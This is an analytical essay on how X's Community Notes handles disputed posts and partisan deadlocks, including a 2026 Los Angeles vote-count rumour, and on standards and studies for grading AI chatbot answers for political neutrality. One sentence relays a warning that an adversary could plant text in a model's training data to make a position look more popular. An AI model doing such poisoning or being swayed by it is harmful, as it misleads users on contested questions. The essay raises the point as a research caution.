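How much more a wrong note should count than a correct one is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how quickly notes appear. Suppose 100 false or disputed posts each have one proposed note, and 80 of the notes are correct. Each post gets 10,000 views, 8,000 of them in the first 15 hours. A platform could show every note immediately, or wait 15 hours and show only the 20 notes that pass an agreement test, 19 of which are correct.

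| | Views with a correct note | Views with a wrong note |
|---|---|---|
| Show all notes immediately | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Wait for agreement | 38,000 | 2,000 |

Waiting prevents 198,000 views of wrong notes but also prevents 762,000 views of correct ones. Waiting is better only if a view of a wrong note does more than about 3.8 times as much harm as a view of a correct note does good.

These numbers are invented, and early notes about breaking news may be much less accurate. If only 60 of the 100 notes were correct, waiting would be better if a wrong note did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct one did good. Accuracy that low seems possible, since the crowds in Godel and colleagues' study matched fact-checkers on fewer than 63% of fresh stories, though those crowds had no notes to help them. Wrong notes can also make people distrust later notes that are correct, and the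 table doesn't count that harm.

A strict rule that withholds correct notes may also lead contributors to write fewer notes later, including correct ones. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* reports that contributors write more notes after having one published. The study compares contributors whose notes fell just above or just below the publication threshold, so differences in motivation are unlikely to explain the result.

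Evidence from fast-moving events supports the critics' complaint that too few posts get notes, but it doesn't show that notes published earlier would be accurate. Around election day in 2024, a writer for Indicator reviewed 491 posts in a group on X devoted to election integrity and saw a note on only one, although X had promised notes at "lightning speed". Most of the posts were second-hand accounts, often with little more than suggestive emojis, so many contained no clear claim to correct.

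The argument for waiting is weaker once the facts are available. In March 2026 a judge in Dallas County, Texas, extended voting by two hours because a new rule had confused people about where to vote. International Business Times UK reported that a post calling the extension proof of fraud in favour of Democrats got over 270,000 views and went without a note for more than seven months. If contributors proposed a correct note during that time, the uncertainty of breaking news can't justify leaving it unpublished.

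## When one side is wrong about the facts

Some correct notes never appear because one side won't accept them, however good the evidence is. Every rule that requires approval from both sides gives each side a partisan veto, the power to block a correct answer by withholding its agreement. People can use this veto without intending to. A rater who marks a correction as unhelpful because they believe the rumour affects the result as much as one who does so knowing the rumour is false.

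The same power protects a minority when the majority is wrong. A rule that uses only ratings can't distinguish the two cases, because in both, one side approves and the other doesn't.

### A rumour about 24,000 votes

Los Angeles held a nonpartisan primary for mayor on 2 June 2026. The leading candidates were Mayor Karen Bass and council member Nithya Raman, both Democrats, and Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality television star. On election night, news sites showed an update in which Bass and Raman gained thousands of votes and Pratt gained none. Posts on X claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes and that this proved fraud.

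The Los Angeles Times' *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about L.A. vote count* (2026) traced the update to the Associated Press, which collects results from election officials and sends them to news outlets. Its automated feed had copied one county update in two parts. At about 8:35 p.m., the feed showed no new votes for Pratt and eight other candidates. A minute later, it showed new votes for Pratt but none for Bass or Raman. Together, the two parts gave Pratt 21,870 votes, Bass 12,850 and Raman 9,521. Someone who took a screenshot of the second part could just as easily have claimed that Bass had received no new votes.

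The county said Pratt had gained votes in every update it released. PolitiFact checked this against independent sources, including a project that saves each update from the county's website, and found no batch without votes for Pratt. *DOJ debunks social media claim of discrepancy in LA mayor voting count* (Iyer, 2026) reports that Bill Essayli, a Trump appointee who leads the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and called the claim false. Earlier the same day he had alleged other election fraud in California, so he had little reason to protect the state's reputation, which makes his statement a good example of testimony against interest. *Voter fraud or a 'red mirage'?*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, also explained that the apparent gap came from how news sites displayed the data.

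DiResta downloaded the public Community Notes data on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said the claim was false, and eight defended it. None of the 60 had reached Helpful status.

DiResta concludes that the raters were deadlocked. She relies on NoteTracker, a tool from Toronto Metropolitan University that separates notes with too few ratings from notes that raters disagree about. It classified nearly all the notes about Pratt as "No Consensus". In her view, a party motivated to believe a falsehood can veto a basic fact-check.

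### Who was disagreeing

The NoteTracker result is good evidence that the notes didn't fail for lack of ratings, but weaker evidence that Republican contributors in general rejected them. DiResta used the notes and their status history, which don't show how each person voted. The raters also may not have been typical of their side, because contributors mostly rate notes on posts they come across, and these posts spread through accounts that were already alleging fraud.

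Suppose X has 1,000 right-leaning contributors, and 100 of them follow the accounts that spread the rumour. Ten of those followers and 540 of the other 900 contributors would accept a note correcting it, or 55% of the total. But if only the 100 followers rate the note, X will measure right-leaning approval at 10%, and the two sides will appear deadlocked.

DiResta acknowledges that the pool of raters depends on who saw a post, but replies that these posts had millions of views. That makes a shortage of raters unlikely, but a post can reach millions of people who mostly think alike. Organised voting is another possibility, since Columbia Journalism Review found Telegram channels that asked followers to vote down notes. Poor writing is a less likely explanation, because about fifty notes by many different people and several AI systems would all have had to be badly written.

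X could test these explanations by asking randomly chosen right-leaning contributors to rate the stuck notes. If most of them accepted the correction, the original raters were unrepresentative, and X could fix the problem by choosing raters differently. If most of them rejected it, DiResta would be right about the wider deadlock, and recruiting more raters wouldn't help. Until someone does this or analyses the individual ratings, the case shows a deadlock among the people who rated the notes and only suggests one between the parties. The 51 notes also count as one case, because they all correct the same rumour.

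### Equal rules and unequal results

A platform can apply a symmetric rule and still correct one party more often than the other. A rule is symmetric if swapping the party labels in the data would swap the results and change nothing else. A speed limit is symmetric in this sense, but if one group of drivers speeds more often, its members will get more fines. People often conclude from unequal corrections that a platform's rule is biased, but supporters of one party may spread falsehoods more often. Researchers have to measure whether they do.

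A rule that requires agreement can also produce unequal results, as long as some people on the side that is wrong concede. Suppose supporters of party A write 300 false posts and supporters of party B write 100. Every false post gets a correct note, which the other party always accepts. The note appears only if enough of the poster's own side accept it too. The table shows how many notes appear.

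| How often each side concedes | Notes on A's posts | Notes on B's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides accept 25% of corrections | 75 | 25 |
| A accepts 5%, B accepts 25% | 15 | 25 |
| Neither side accepts any | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the published notes correctly reflect that A's supporters wrote three times as many false posts as B's. If the platform tried to look fair by publishing 25 notes for each party, it would hide 50 correct ones. In the second row, A's supporters refuse to admit their mistakes, which makes them seem more truthful than B's. In the last row, readers learn nothing about either side from the system.

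The number of published notes depends on how many posts are misleading, how many of those receive a good note, and how often the poster's own side accepts the note. A difference between the parties could come from any of these.

### Which side shares more misinformation

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 American election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

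The researchers compared the news sites that each group's members had linked to before the suspensions. Eight fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Because the researchers knew that critics would dispute those ratings, they also had a politically balanced panel of 970 ordinary Americans rate the sites. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. It had also shared far more of these links by the ratings of the panel's Republicans alone, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*.

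The Republican-only ratings are the most persuasive part of the study, since a bias against conservatives is unlikely to explain them. But the panel rated sites rather than individual claims, and a disreputable site can publish a true story. The panel size and number of sites match those in Pennycook and Rand's earlier study, where much of the distrust came from people who had never heard of a site. If these are the same ratings, some sites may have scored badly just because raters hadn't heard of them.

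The study also doesn't establish why Twitter suspended anyone or whether the company was neutral. It shows that a neutral policy against misinformation could have produced unequal suspensions, so the inequality alone isn't evidence of bias. Its authors add that people who post political hashtags aren't typical of their parties and that the pattern could differ in other periods.

### Whose posts get published notes

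Renault and colleagues studied notes on individual posts instead of ratings of whole sites. They inferred each poster's politics mainly from the accounts the poster followed. Of the 19,569 notes that reached Helpful status, 13,658 were on posts by Republicans and 5,911 on posts by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3.

Two factors contribute about equally to this ratio. Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and a note on a Republican's post was about 1.5 times as likely to reach Helpful status (10.41% compared with 6.78%). When the researchers used only one of their two methods for inferring people's politics from the accounts they follow, the overall ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method, but Republicans still received more published notes.

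The number of posts doesn't explain why Republicans received more notes. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans, even after Musk bought the platform. Nudo and colleagues, who analyse the same number of notes as Renault and colleagues (218,382), count 18,251 Republican and 20,889 Democratic accounts whose posts attracted proposed notes. Contributors therefore proposed about seven notes per Republican account and four per Democratic account. Some very active or famous accounts may attract many of these notes, so the ratio of 2.3, which describes posts, doesn't mean that 2.3 times as many Republicans as Democrats mislead people.

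A more serious objection is that contributors choose which posts to check. *Request a Note* (2025) found that even among posts for which users had requested a note, Republicans' posts were more likely to get one. Its authors call this hard to interpret, because those posts may be more misleading or contributors may be choosing political targets. A critic of Renault and colleagues argues on the blog Science 2.0 that a crowd's verdict means little if its members think alike, and compares it to astrologers reviewing papers on astrology.

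Renault and colleagues reply that if Democrats had simply proposed too many notes, requiring cross-partisan agreement should have reduced the gap. Instead, Republicans' posts received 60% of proposed notes and 70% of published ones. That is a strong answer to the claim that Democrats outnumbered Republicans among contributors, but a weaker one to the possibility that the Republicans who volunteer are unusually willing to correct their own side. If they accepted such corrections 1.5 times as readily as Democratic volunteers did, that alone could explain the difference in publication rates. If Republican raters instead concede less often, as the Los Angeles case might suggest, the ratio of 2.3 understates the difference in misleading posts.

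Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on posts from Joe Biden's account, and 13 reached Helpful status. Renault and colleagues cite this to show that a proposed note doesn't prove a post is misleading. Many of those notes may well have been partisan complaints, but the rate would have been just as low if Democrats had vetoed correct notes. Someone would have to check the notes to find out why so few succeeded.

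Deleted posts are another possible source of error. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* points out that notes lead some people to delete the corrected posts, and the researchers may have been unable to identify who wrote posts that were already gone. If Democrats deleted corrected posts more often, the sample would make Republicans look worse. But the difference would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that users had deleted 33.4% of posts with Helpful notes. At that rate, the two parties' true totals would be equal only if Democrats had deleted about 60% of their corrected posts and Republicans about 7%.

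Together, these checks make it likely that Republicans' posts on X were misleading more often in this period, but they don't establish that the true ratio was 2.3.

### Other countries and false beliefs on the left

The American pattern also appears elsewhere, though the evidence is thinner. Mosleh and his colleagues report that in a survey experiment in 16 countries, conservatives shared more false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. Conservative politicians in Britain and Germany also linked to lower-quality news sites than liberal politicians did.

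The gap varies by country and over time. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that the share of Republican politicians' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the share for Democrats stayed below 1%. The paper treats the United States as different from the other countries it covers, which is a reason not to apply the American figures abroad.

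*The Misleading count* reports two experiments, one in the United States and one in Britain, that produced a different result. Researchers showed people social media posts and asked how likely they were to share them. Republicans were less likely to share the posts than Democrats, and British Conservatives were less likely to than Labour voters. Because the researchers chose the posts, the experiments measured how people respond to the same kind of material, not how much of it they see in daily life. Conservatives might still share more misinformation online because they see more of it. The researchers also tried showing a count of "misleading" tags with each post. The highest count reduced Labour voters' willingness to share about three times as much as Conservatives', so the two sides may also differ in how readily they accept a correction.

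The choice of topic also affects which side looks worse. *Believing and sharing misinformation, fact-checks, and accurate information on social media*, a study of anxiety during COVID-19, suggests that partisan gaps in false belief may depend more on the issues researchers choose than on lasting differences between the sides. People are more likely to believe false claims about an issue when their own party's leaders make them. In Renault and colleagues' data, Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with published notes about health but 64% of those about the economy.

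The left also spreads falsehoods, such as the doctored billboard image in NewsGuard's midterm sample. Democrats wrote 30% of the posts with published notes, and more than a third of those about the economy. Liberals who follow hardline liberal accounts also see more misinformation, according to *Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives*. *Reason* magazine suggests that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to share dubious explanations for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016, but it gives no data.

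Democrats can use the partisan veto too. If a Democrat lost an election and supporters believed that hackers had changed the vote totals, left-leaning raters could block every note that cited the official count. Even if one party spreads more falsehoods overall, determining who is wrong in a new dispute still requires evidence about that dispute.

### Ways out of a deadlock

When a note fails, ordinary readers of X see nothing, so they can't tell whether contributors rejected a correction, disagreed about it or never wrote one. Without deciding who is right, X could tell them that a note exists and that raters are divided, and link to the note's sources. This would take little work. X could also say when both sides have rejected a note, so that readers don't assume raters were divided.

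A "No Consensus" label may make a settled fact look doubtful. DiResta points out that the phrase sounds like a shortage of evidence, although the records in Los Angeles were clear. A group could also cast public doubt on any correction by voting against it.

A platform could fall back on experts or official records by letting fact-checkers review notes that have many ratings but no agreement. In Los Angeles, they could have compared the claim with the county's updates within hours. DiResta thinks that Twitter would probably have labelled the posts this way in 2020 or 2022. This remedy would have helped the most with the Pratt rumour, but it brings back the distrust that led platforms to try notes.

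An explanation may reduce that distrust. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) compared community notes with simple expert flags. When misleading posts from their own side carried a note instead of a flag, Trump supporters rated them 4.5 percentage points more misleading, and Biden supporters rated them 2.4 points more misleading. The effects are small, but they show some willingness to concede on both sides, and they suggest that experts who overrule a deadlock should publish a full note.

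Published records can be misread, too. An X tool that drafts notes with AI checked the Pratt screenshot against news sites and at first wrote that the results showed a batch without votes for him. The screenshot was real, but it reflected a delay in the feed, not the county's count. The note later gave the correct explanation. A system that automatically trusted published figures could have confirmed the rumour in its first hours, when it was spreading. Officials can also be wrong, as the Iraq case showed.

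A platform could define the sides separately for each issue, since people who disagree about taxes may agree about vaccines. This would help when a general left–right scale treats political opponents as independent judges even though they share a bias, as two fans of the same football team might. But it can make a deadlock worse. Suppose 40 of 100 right-leaning raters trust the vote count and 60 don't, while all 100 left-leaning raters trust it. If the sides are based on party, a correction gets 40% approval on the right and might pass a lenient threshold. If they are based on trust in the count, the 40 move to the other group, so approval is 100% in one group and zero in the other, and the correction can't pass any rule that requires support from both.

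Using a separate viewpoint for each topic also requires more data, because each topic has fewer ratings than the whole platform. Whoever draws the boundaries between topics can also affect the result. A rumour about a vote count in a mayoral race could belong to local politics, election fraud or statistics, and different raters might count as opponents in each.

X weights raters by their consistency, limiting the influence of those who often disagree with notes' final status. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues argue in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) that this encourages people to vote with the expected winner. They studied ratings from before and after Twitter, as X was then called, introduced such a rule in September 2022. The share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. The share of their ratings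 that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

If people who would have conceded or objected honestly start copying the majority, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. But the cause is uncertain because, around the same time, Twitter expanded the feature nationwide, changed owners and relaxed its definition of a helpful note. The researchers partly address this by following 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change. These people's ratings became less closely tied to their viewpoints, but events on the platform could also have affected their ratings.

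Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a different way to weight raters. Their method first fits the usual model and predicts every rating. It then squares the difference between each actual rating and its prediction, and averages these squared errors for each person. Finally, it fits the model again, weighting each person by 1 divided by their average. A rater whose average squared error is 0.01 counts nine times as much as one whose average is 0.09. People who disagree with the majority can keep their influence as long as they disagree predictably. On data from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

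Predicting ratings well is different from identifying true notes, and the difference is crucial in a partisan deadlock. Suppose one conservative rejects every correction of a Republican. The model learns to expect this, so its average squared error on her ratings might be only 0.01. Another conservative accepts one in five, when the evidence convinces him. If the model predicts 0.2 each time, its average squared error on his ratings is 0.16. The first rater would get 16 times the weight of the second, although the second rater's agreement is the informative one. The gap would be smaller if other conservatives accepted the same notes, because the model could then predict his approval. Still, the method protects honest dissent and stubborn refusal equally, so it would probably not have published the Los Angeles notes and could have strengthened the veto.

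Weighting people by how often later evidence proved them right would avoid this problem. A rater who had rejected many notes that records later confirmed would lose influence. But someone would have to decide which records were enough to confirm or refute each note.

### Who decides that a side is wrong

To publish a note over one side's objections, someone has to decide that the objections are mistaken. Platforms adopted cross-partisan agreement largely to avoid giving anyone that job. If X's staff could override a deadlock whenever they thought one party was wrong, users would have to trust them, and the agreement rule would matter only when the company had no strong opinion. Public bodies with equal numbers from each party face a similar problem when their members split evenly.

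A platform could reduce this discretion by choosing its standards before a dispute starts. For example, it could announce that archived county updates will settle claims about what a county reported. Representatives of both parties could approve the standards before anyone knew which party they would hurt next. Reviewers would then only have to decide whether a standard covered a particular claim.

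That decision can be difficult too, and people who already believe an election was stolen may reject any record that officials produced. In Los Angeles, people spreading the rumour accused the same authorities who published the count. The independent logs help because they captured each update at the time, so the county couldn't have quietly changed its figures afterwards. But because the logs copied the county's own numbers, they can prove that it never reported a batch without votes for Pratt but not that it counted every ballot honestly.

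A reviewer could therefore overrule raters on the claim about the 24,000 votes and leave wider arguments about the election to the usual agreement rule. This narrow exception would miss many false posts, because people could hint at fraud without making a claim that any record could settle.

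## Grading AI answers by approval from both sides

When raters disagree about a note, X can leave the post without one, but a chatbot has to give the person who asked some reply, even if it is a refusal. Grading AI answers therefore requires a standard, such as maximum equal approval, that identifies the best available answer to a disputed question even when no answer would reach a fixed level of approval on both sides.

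### How the standard picks an answer

Each candidate answer to a question has two scores, s₁ and s₂, which are its average approval from each of two opposed sides on a scale from 0 to 1. Stray and colleagues first discard every answer for which some alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. From these they choose the one with the smallest gap between the sides:

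chosen answer = the answer on the Pareto frontier that minimises |s₁ − s₂|

Without the first step, the rule could pick an answer that both sides dislike equally. An answer that scores 0.3 on each side has no gap between its scores, but the first step removes it if another answer scores 0.6 and 0.7.

The researchers also consider two other ways to pick from the frontier. One minimises the ratio between the two scores, and the other maximises the lower score, which is the lowest-group rule. In theory, all three methods give the same answer. If writers could produce endless small variations of a text, the frontier would be a continuous downward curve and cross the line of equal approval exactly once. Moving away from that point in either direction widens the gap and reduces the lower score.

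With only a few candidates, the rules can pick different answers. Suppose one answer scores 0.55 and 0.57, and another scores 0.80 and 0.56. Both are on the frontier, because each is better for one side. The gap rule picks the first answer, which lowers one side's approval by 0.25 and raises the other's by 0.01. The lowest-group rule picks the second. In the study's data the choice of rule hardly mattered, because the same type of answer won on 60% of issues under all three rules.

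### Who the sides are

The standard sorts people into sides separately for each issue, by their answer to one survey question. On the carbon tax, for example, one side favours taxing corporations on their emissions and the other opposes it. Community Notes instead uses one viewpoint factor for each rater, whatever the topic.

The study's participants each stated a position on four issues, and most gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers. Their views on labour unions and the death penalty were largely unrelated to the main left–right division. An answer about the death penalty could therefore please liberals and conservatives equally and still annoy most people who oppose executions.

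A single question also hides differences within each side. On gun control, participants had to choose between stricter measures and broad Second Amendment rights, although some people want both. When Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues asked Americans a question with the same wording in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), they found six distinct viewpoints. The definition of maximum equal approval allows more than two sides, but Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit.

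Someone then has to decide which groups to include. Stray and his colleagues suggest a clustering method that guarantees a place to any sufficiently like-minded group above a certain size. If an answer has room for four positions, the threshold is a quarter of the population. A position qualifies because enough people hold it, regardless of how good its arguments are. Stray warns that an adversary could exploit this by making a position look more popular than it is, for instance by planting text in a model's training data.

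### Why its authors call it neutrality

Stray considered other goals before settling on neutrality, including an AI system that never changes anyone's political opinions. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but it would have to hide good evidence or argue against it, because good evidence changes minds. Accuracy is not enough either, since true statements can mislead. An answer about the minimum wage could accurately describe three studies that found job losses and leave out every study that found none.

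Stray borrowed his standard from Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which the main participants in a dispute should all be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits, even if they still disagree with each other. He justifies equal approval by the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, and says the views themselves may not be equally good. The 2026 paper adds the practical purpose of keeping both sides' trust, on the grounds that one source everyone trusts is better than several that are each trusted by only one camp.

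Neither argument depends on the chosen answer being true, and Stray's flat-earth example shows how far seeking approval from both sides can differ from seeking the truth. He would include the best arguments for a flat earth if the user believed in one or if an important policy debate depended on the question, though he would not want a model to hedge every mention of a round earth. He hopes the arguments for a round earth would be more convincing, but the reader would still see the best case for a false view and have to work out that it was false.

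Other critics of equal approval care more about justice than truth. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and others argue that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues reply that the less powerful group is often the smaller one, and that equal approval gives a small group more weight than its numbers would. That doesn't help a less powerful group that is larger, such as tenants in a dispute with a few big landlords. The researchers start from equality because, they say, people disagree about which side has more power, but they allow that some cases may need something else.

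### What 7,434 Americans approved of

To test the standard, the researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans are closely divided and collected ten questions about each, almost all adapted from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from strongly in favour of a policy, through neutral, to strongly against it. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each answered all 200 questions, in about 150 words per answer. These are the "default" answers, written without instructions about political stance.

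GPT 5.4 wrote three more answers to each question, which brought the total to 1,600. One argued for the policy, one argued against it, and the third was a balanced answer that GPT 5.4 made by condensing the other two. The balanced answer had a short opening, equally long paragraphs for each side, and a closing paragraph that discussed the trade-offs without taking a side.

Each participant read one answer on each of four randomly assigned issues, without knowing which model had written it. Participants stated their own position on each issue before reading the answer, and afterward said how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

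The researchers converted "strongly disagree" to 0, "disagree" to 0.25, a neutral response to 0.5, "agree" to 0.75 and "strongly agree" to 1. A score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating, not the percentage of a side that approved. It could result from 72% choosing "agree" and everyone else being neutral, or from 68% strongly agreeing and 32% strongly disagreeing. An answer that divided a side in the second way would be a much worse basis for a shared source of information.

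The table gives average scores for agreement with the approval statement. The last column counts the issues on which each type of answer was the best-balanced on the frontier.

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
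| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, one-sided conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, one-sided liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 on both sides. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 on both. The researchers call this high approval, which overstates scores that fall between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". Still, the results show that people who disagree about a policy can like the same description of the disagreement.

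The winner on any single issue is less certain than the overall averages. About 186 people rated each type of answer on each issue, or roughly 93 per side. If individual ratings typically differed from their average by 0.25, each side's average would have a margin of error of about 0.05, enough to change the order of two types of answer with close scores.

Default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all got higher approval from liberals than from conservatives. General distrust of AI among conservatives can't easily explain this, because conservatives rated the balanced answers almost as highly as liberals did. Switching GPT from default to balanced answers raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by only 0.03. The lean varied by issue, and on school vouchers and hate speech most of the default answers did better with conservatives.

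Grok's default answers had the same average gap as the balanced answers, 0.01, but both sides liked them less. Grok's answers reached the frontier on only one issue. They also had larger gaps on individual issues, leaning liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation, which offset each other in the average.

On average, each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued only its own case. The drop was much larger for conservatives on abortion (26%) and for liberals on moving police funding to social services (14%). The researchers attribute these drops to people who object to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote that school vouchers had no second side to consider, and presumably some people feel the same about abortion.

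The researchers infer from the small average loss that partisans might be willing to use a balanced model. Approval did correlate strongly with participants saying they would use the AI again. However, participants were paid to read whatever answer they got and never had to choose between a balanced chatbot and one that agreed with them.

All types of answer, especially the defaults, scored lower when the question was politically or emotionally charged. A test that uses only calm survey questions would therefore make models look better than they are in many real arguments.

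A side might gain under the gap rule by rating harshly. If conservatives took 0.15 off every score, the balanced answer would average 0.53 among them and 0.69 among liberals, a gap of 0.16. The one-sided conservative answer would average 0.59 and 0.48, a gap of 0.11, so it would win under the gap rule. The balanced answer would still win under the lowest-group rule, by 0.53 to 0.48. The study's participants had no reason to rate harshly, but people might if they knew that their ratings would decide what a chatbot told everyone.

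### Would the standard favour accurate answers?

The study's most important limit is that it asked no purely factual questions, so the high scores for balanced answers provide no evidence about how the standard would treat a question with a correct answer.

In an appendix, Stray and colleagues hypothesize that grading answers by approval from both sides would make models more factually accurate, and they leave this for future work to test. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so an answer that contains one would lose approval and a more accurate answer would replace it. They also suspect that most disputes of fact are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them.

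The mechanism could work if people penalise false claims more than unwelcome true ones. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.68 on both sides. Adding a claim that helps one side raises that side's approval by 0.02. The other side lowers its rating by 0.08 if the claim is false but only by 0.02 if it is true. If the writer adds one false claim for each side, both scores fall to 0.62 and the answer drops off the frontier. If the added claims are true, both scores stay at 0.68 and the answer stays on the frontier.

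But the evidence on a factual question is often lopsided. If only one side has a strong true claim to add, its approval rises to 0.70 and the other side's falls to 0.66. The answer without the claim then scores better under the standard, because both sides approve of it equally, or the writer is led to look for something to say for the other side. In the Los Angeles case, an answer that cited the county's records would satisfy people who trusted the count and irritate those who believed the rumour, so a writer who wanted equal approval would have a reason to soften it.

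The standard also can't correct an error that nobody objects to. If both sides believe a falsehood, as both parties did about Iraq's weapons, removing it from an answer could even lower approval on both sides.

The researchers support their prediction with the work of Martel and colleagues, who found that partisans are fairly good at flagging their opponents' falsehoods. This evidence is relevant, but the people in those studies were looking for misleading content, while participants in the approval study read a short answer and said whether they liked it. People who aren't looking for errors will probably miss more of them.

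Participants' comments give a rough idea of what they noticed. The researchers used an AI model to classify comments from people who rated an answer very high or very low. Depending on the type of answer, 45% to 60% of people who disliked it complained that it was one-sided, and only 4% to 6% mentioned a factual error. Without a fact-check of the answers, we can't tell whether they contained few errors or readers rarely noticed them. People who liked an answer praised its accuracy in 26% of comments on one-sided answers but only 13% of comments on balanced ones. This may be because people tend to see accuracy in arguments they already accept.

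People rated answers that argued only their own side about as fair as balanced answers, which they rated at most 2% less fair on average. Readers therefore can't be relied on to object when an answer leaves out their opponents' best evidence, so the objection has to come from the opponents. Opponents do object, and one-sided answers scored below 0.50 with the other side, but it isn't clear from that score whether they were objecting to bad arguments or good ones.

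To test whether people mark down claims for being false or for being unwelcome, researchers could make several versions of one balanced answer, adding to some a false claim that helps one side and to others a true claim that the other side would find equally unwelcome. If the other side marked down the false claims much more than the true ones, that would support the prediction in the appendix. If it marked down both equally, the standard would remove unwelcome facts as readily as errors.

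### Slant, coverage and the developers' own tests

Developers have a commercial reason to measure neutrality, partly because of the White House's July 2025 order on AI that the government buys. But the political scientist Andrew Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's effort "doesn't yet offer guidance" on how to define or measure ideological bias. Several groups have proposed their own definitions, which differ from one another.

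Hall and his colleagues Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans which way the answers leaned, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Many Democrats saw the lean too. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them.

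Perceived slant and approval do not always match. In the approval study, a test based only on the gap between the sides would have ranked Grok's default answers equal to the balanced ones.

Poole-Dayan and her co-authors measured how many viewpoints an answer represents. Their "Overton window" is the set of reasonable answers to a question, including any that a large part of the population would accept. They had 1,208 Americans write their views on some of 60 questions, rate how well answers from eight models represented those views, and vote on one another's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint rate the answer at least 4 out of 5, on average, for representing them. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints its answer covers, averaged over all the questions.

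The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer left out more than half of the viewpoints. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models represented it, the score would be only 0.69. This score counts each viewpoint equally, however few people hold it, so an answer on gun control that represented two of the six viewpoints would score 0.33. A second version weights viewpoints by how many people hold them. The same answer would score about 0.66 on that version, because roughly two-thirds of participants held one of those two views.

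Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore always rewards adding another perspective, even though the addition may annoy other groups and make the answer harder to read. This is true of the basic definition, but in practice the score depends on people's ratings. A crowded answer could push a group's average rating below 4, and that group would then no longer count as covered.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their results with the perceived-slant scores and found that models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). They conclude that neutrality and representation are distinct, which is conceptually plausible, but the comparison covers only seven models and 15 questions. With seven unrelated pairs of scores, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about a third of the time.

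A model could also inflate its coverage by listing views that hardly anyone holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the perspectives in an answer that people support. If people hold five views on a question and a model lists ten, of which four match, its coverage is 80% and its validity is 40%. Validity resembles precision, but it measures support instead of truth, so a popular falsehood would count as valid.

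*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models represent fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. A model could therefore pass a test with only neutral questions and still tell partisans mostly what they want to hear.

The developers' tests use AI models as graders. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 scores each reply from 0 to 1 for bias. A reply counts as biased if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's slant, states political opinions as the model's own, covers one side more than the other, or refuses without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly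 worded liberal questions produced the most bias.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 100 were political, up to 1% of political replies could show bias under the same estimate.

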